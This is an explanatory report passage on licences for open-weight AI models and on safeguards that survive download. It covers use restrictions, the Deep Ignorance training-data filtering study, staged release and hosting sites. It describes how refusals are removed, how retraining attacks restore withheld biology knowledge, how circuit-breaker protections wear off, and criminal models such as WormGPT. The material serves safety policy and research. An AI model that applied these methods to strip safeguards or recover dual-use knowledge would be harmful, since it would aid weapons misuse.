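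The older Gemma models, which Google offers for download, have similar terms. Under the *Gemma Terms of Use*, anyone who passes on a copy must bind the next person to the same list of forbidden uses. Google says the terms apply wherever a user got the model, though a court might not hold someone to terms they never saw. Google also reserves the right to restrict forbidden use "remotely or otherwise". It could do this to a customer who runs Gemma on Google's cloud, but it has no obvious way to reach a copy on an offline computer.

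OpenAI took a different approach with gpt-oss, a pair of models it released in August 2025. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), they come with Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that lists no forbidden uses, and a separate two-sentence usage policy. In the first sentence, OpenAI says it wants people to use its tools safely, responsibly and democratically. In the second, the user agrees to obey the law. Making a nerve agent breaks this policy because it is a crime, so the policy adds almost nothing to the criminal law. Removing the models' refusals doesn't break the policy unless a law forbids it.

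DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 under the MIT licence, which requires little more than that users keep the copyright notice. The terms for DeepSeek's own chatbot let the company close accounts and report suspected crimes, but they don't apply to someone who runs R1 on their own computer.

| Model | Forbidden uses | Stated consequence of dangerous use |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | Binding list that includes weapons | Meta may end the licence; the user must delete the model |
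| Gemma, before Gemma 4 | Binding list in a separate policy | Google may restrict use or end the licence; the user must delete the model |
| gpt-oss | Whatever the law forbids | None |
| DeepSeek-R1 | None | None |

The developer would struggle to detect a breach of any of these licences. OpenAI says that gpt-oss runs on users' own computers or through hosting companies, not through OpenAI's API. A hosting company could notice forbidden requests if it looked for them. If users run the model on their own computers, discovery depends on an acquaintance, an informer or the police.

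### Why developers are dropping the lists

Google moved Gemma 4 to the Apache licence in spring 2026. Google's *Gemma 4* says the company was responding to feedback and wanted to support developers "without restrictive barriers". Meta used the same licence in August for a small model, Muse Glimmer, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). For its much larger Muse Spark Open, released in October, Meta wrote its own licence with limited commercial terms.

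A likely reason, which Klyman suggested in 2024, is that use restrictions can drive away customers, because a business's lawyers may advise it to pick a model without them. Developers also can't enforce the restrictions against criminals, so they have less reason to keep them.

The same lack of enforcement may once have encouraged long lists of banned uses. In Klyman's sample, developers that released their main models openly banned an average of 24.5 categories of use, compared with 20 for the others. Klyman thought one reason might be that a ban has fewer downsides for a developer that can't enforce it anyway. Only seven of the 30 developers banned weapons content by name, and four of them (AI2, Meta, Mistral and Stability AI) released their main models openly.

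Neumann and Jones (2024), in *PRISM*, regrouped the same data and got a different overall result, with open developers writing fewer rules in most categories. But the category closest to mass-casualty weapons is sensitive and high-risk uses, which includes threats to national security. There, open developers averaged 2.23 rules and closed developers 1.11, even though open developers are less able to enforce them.

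Google's change of licence is about the closest anyone has come to comparing similar models with and without a written ban. It is still a poor test, because Gemma 4 is also more capable than its predecessors and Google can't count how often people misuse any of these models.

### Enforcement on the record

There is very little public evidence of these licences being enforced. Henderson and Lemley found that no model developer had sued a user for breaking its terms, and that finding covers downloadable models too. The closest thing to a test was a case that San Francisco itself brought over altered image models. Developers may have privately asked hosts to remove material, but no known case involves a weapon.

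Klyman describes several legal obstacles besides the doubt about whether anyone owns copyright in a model. One concerns Responsible AI Licences, standard licences that list forbidden uses. A critic Klyman cites argues that users who pass on a model under one of these licences don't have to enforce the restrictions against the next user, and that the developer can't sue that next user either. If the critic is right, the ban weakens each time someone shares the model.

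Nobody seems to have a reliable count of the models in circulation with their refusals removed. Klyman reports that more than 3,000 models on Hugging Face used Meta's Llama 2 licence, but most of these are probably harmless adaptations for a particular language or business, and the figure excludes models shared privately. Neumann and Jones give two examples of models that criminals adapted, WormGPT and FraudGPT, which sellers offered for hacking and phishing. The threat of losing a licence is unlikely to deter people who build products for criminals.

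### Leaving the knowledge out

Some safeguards could survive a download because they don't depend on the user's cooperation. The best studied is removing dangerous material from a model's training text. Retraining can bring out knowledge that a model was only taught to withhold, but if the model never learned the material, an attacker has to teach it.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text. One was trained on unfiltered text, while the others were trained on text filtered to remove dual-use biology.

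The filter worked in two stages. Simple software first looked for terms from a list that another model had drawn up from about 24,000 scientific documents. More than 90% of the training documents contained too few of these terms to need a closer look. A small classifier, trained partly on examples that experts had labelled, then judged the rest. This classifier used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model. The researchers also tried a stricter version that skipped the classifier and removed every document the first stage had flagged, 8% to 9% of the total.

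The researchers measured the result with biology questions that stand in for weapons knowledge but are not themselves dangerous. The public version of this test is easy to game, since always choosing the longest answer gets 46% right, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also ran a version without answer choices. On that version the filtered models did about as well as chance, and filtering did not lower their scores on unrelated subjects.

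The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by retraining the models on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models resisted this for all 10,000 steps. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after the main training, had consistently failed within several hundred steps. One of these, circuit breaking, scrambles the model's internal processing of harmful material. It also wore off when the researchers retrained the model on harmless text, so a company that adapts a model for its own business could remove the protection by accident.

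These are good results, and the filter protects against a determined misuser better than any licence term does. But the attack took only about 17 hours on two specialised chips, and a well-funded group could easily run a larger one. A group with that much money and expertise may not need the model's help, though, so the filter could still stop the people a model would help most.

A bigger weakness is that a filtered model can use dangerous information if someone supplies it. The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. Their filtered models did well when given each question along with the abstract that contained the answer. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that used both retraining and supplied text.

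O'Brien and colleagues point out that a model probably adds little if an attacker can find the text with a search tool and read it directly. But a model may help most by assembling scattered facts into a plan, as GAO argued about its own tests, and filtering does little to prevent that.

The researchers also tried teaching a model false biology to make it even harder to retrain. This didn't help, and it often raised the model's score on the test, perhaps because the false documents still taught it what biology answers tend to look like.

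It is unclear how well filtering works on the largest models. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as the models in the study, and a model that size might work out some of the missing facts from the science left in its training data. The test also measured factual recall, not the ability to plan or troubleshoot an experiment. Filtering probably suits biology better than hacking, because a developer can hardly remove what an attacker needs to know about software without making the model worse at programming.

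Other evidence is limited. A similar experiment in 2025 used models of up to 500 million parameters and at most 500 steps of retraining. Several large developers had said by then that they filter their training data, but according to O'Brien and colleagues, none had explained precisely what they removed or how well it worked. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says that the model got additional safety training because of the risks of open weights, and that it met the thresholds in Meta's own framework. It describes the additional training as post-training, the kind of safeguard that held up worst against retraining in *Deep Ignorance*.

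Filtering could also help with hosted models. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could train its model without the dual-use material and keep that material in a separate database, which the model could use only when answering trusted users. Someone who jailbroke the public version would have much less to extract. Verified biologists would still get useful answers, so the provider would not have to choose between serving them and stopping attackers when it sets a classifier's threshold.

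### Holding back the strongest models

A developer can also withhold a model's weights or release them later. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally keep their most advanced models closed. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Meta is now also keeping its more advanced Muse Wonder proprietary, for reasons that Meta's Alexandr Wang said relate to security and performance. When Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 in September, it would not say whether it would release the weights, according to *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026).

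In a staged release, the developer first offers the model through its own service, watches how people misuse it, and publishes the weights only if the results are reassuring. This order makes sense because the developer can still withdraw or fix the model during the first stage. Anthropic could take Fable 5 off the market after a jailbreak and bring it back with a new classifier. If it had published the weights, people who had already downloaded them would still have had the version without the fix.

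But one company's caution doesn't bind its competitors. O'Brien and colleagues cite estimates that open-weight models tend to lag six to twelve months behind closed ones. If that lag still holds, Anthropic's June 2026 warning about Mythos 5 without safeguards could apply to a downloadable model between December 2026 and June 2027. Staged release would then have given governments about a year at most to prepare, for instance by tightening controls on the materials an attacker would need.

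Lawmakers can also regulate developers when they release a model, because at that point the developer still controls it and can be found. The EU's AI Act exempts open-source models from some of its duties, but Constantin notes that the exemption does not cover frontier models.

### What hosting sites can do

Most people get open-weight models from companies other than the developer. Some, such as Hugging Face, distribute the files. Others run the model for their customers, and seven, including Groq and Together AI, offered Muse Spark Open on its release day. A company that runs the model can do nearly everything a closed provider does, including filtering requests and closing accounts.

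Klyman found little evidence in 2024 that hosts used the available filters to enforce developers' policies. A host that offers dozens of models has a different list of forbidden uses to enforce for each, and it may lack the expertise to apply a list stricter than its own. It could apply the strictest rule in every category to every model, but this would bar its customers from uses that most of the developers allow.

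Sites that distribute the files have a harder job. Klyman cites research showing that Hugging Face and the software-sharing site GitHub struggled to enforce their own rules across thousands of models. The sites could at least refuse to carry models that people advertise for crime. Taking down a file does not delete the copies people already have, but it makes the model harder for newcomers to find, and an unskilled attacker may depend on finding it easily.

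Hosts matter most for the largest models, which few people can run at home, but running them at home is getting easier. Meta says that two high-end Apple desktop computers, with up to 512 gigabytes of memory each, can run Muse Spark Open. Muse Glimmer, with 30 billion parameters, needs much less memory.

Neumann and Jones propose that developers supply small, separate filters with the model to check requests and answers, and update the filters as new threats appear. Users who failed to install the updates would lose their licence, and the model would stop working. Conversations would stay on the user's machine. Meta already offers separate filters for Llama, including Llama Guard, and recommends that developers use them.

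This proposal could help a hospital or a bank that wants to keep its own staff and customers from misusing a model. It would do much less against someone who controls the computer and wants to remove the filter, because the model would enforce its own licence through software that person can alter.

### The case for open release

Supporters of open release argue that everyone else gains a great deal from it. Much safety research requires the weights, and *Deep Ignorance* would have been impossible on a hosted chatbot. Its researchers published their models so that others could study the filtering's effects. Researchers who test a hosted model's safeguards also risk losing access to it, which can't happen with a model they have downloaded. Klyman notes that some developers of research models leave out use restrictions for fear of discouraging this work.

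Open weights also make users less dependent on a few companies. A hospital can run the model on its own computers without sending patient records to anyone. A business can keep using a version it likes after the developer has moved on, and a government can avoid relying on a foreign supplier that might cut it off. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, is also concerned about competition between countries. In an essay quoted by Fortune, he wrote that American open-source models should be the best in the world and called for removing the hurdles that hold them back. Meta has a commercial interest in this, but the argument about competition has some merit. If American companies stopped publishing weights, many users would switch to Chinese models, and American policy would have even less influence over the safeguards.

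The two sides of the debate over open-weight models disagree most about uplift, meaning how much a model adds to what an attacker could already do. Neumann and Jones describe one camp that wants to restrict release because of threats such as cyberattacks and banned weapons, and another that considers these threats overblown and the benefits large. Both could be right about different models. An open-weight model that is no better than those already available gives an attacker almost nothing new, whatever its licence says. The first open-weight model that can guide a novice through the hard parts of making a biological weapon would be different, because every later copy would have the same ability.

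There is already fairly good evidence that people misuse open models for hacking, since the UK's National Cyber Security Centre named cheap, capable open models as one reason attacks had become cheaper. Nobody has shown that an open-weight model helped with a real biological attack, but this is only weakly reassuring, because such attacks are rare and nobody logs what people ask a model at home. A developer deciding whether to publish a model has to rely on tests done beforehand. Those tests should measure the model with its refusals removed, since a determined misuser would run that version.
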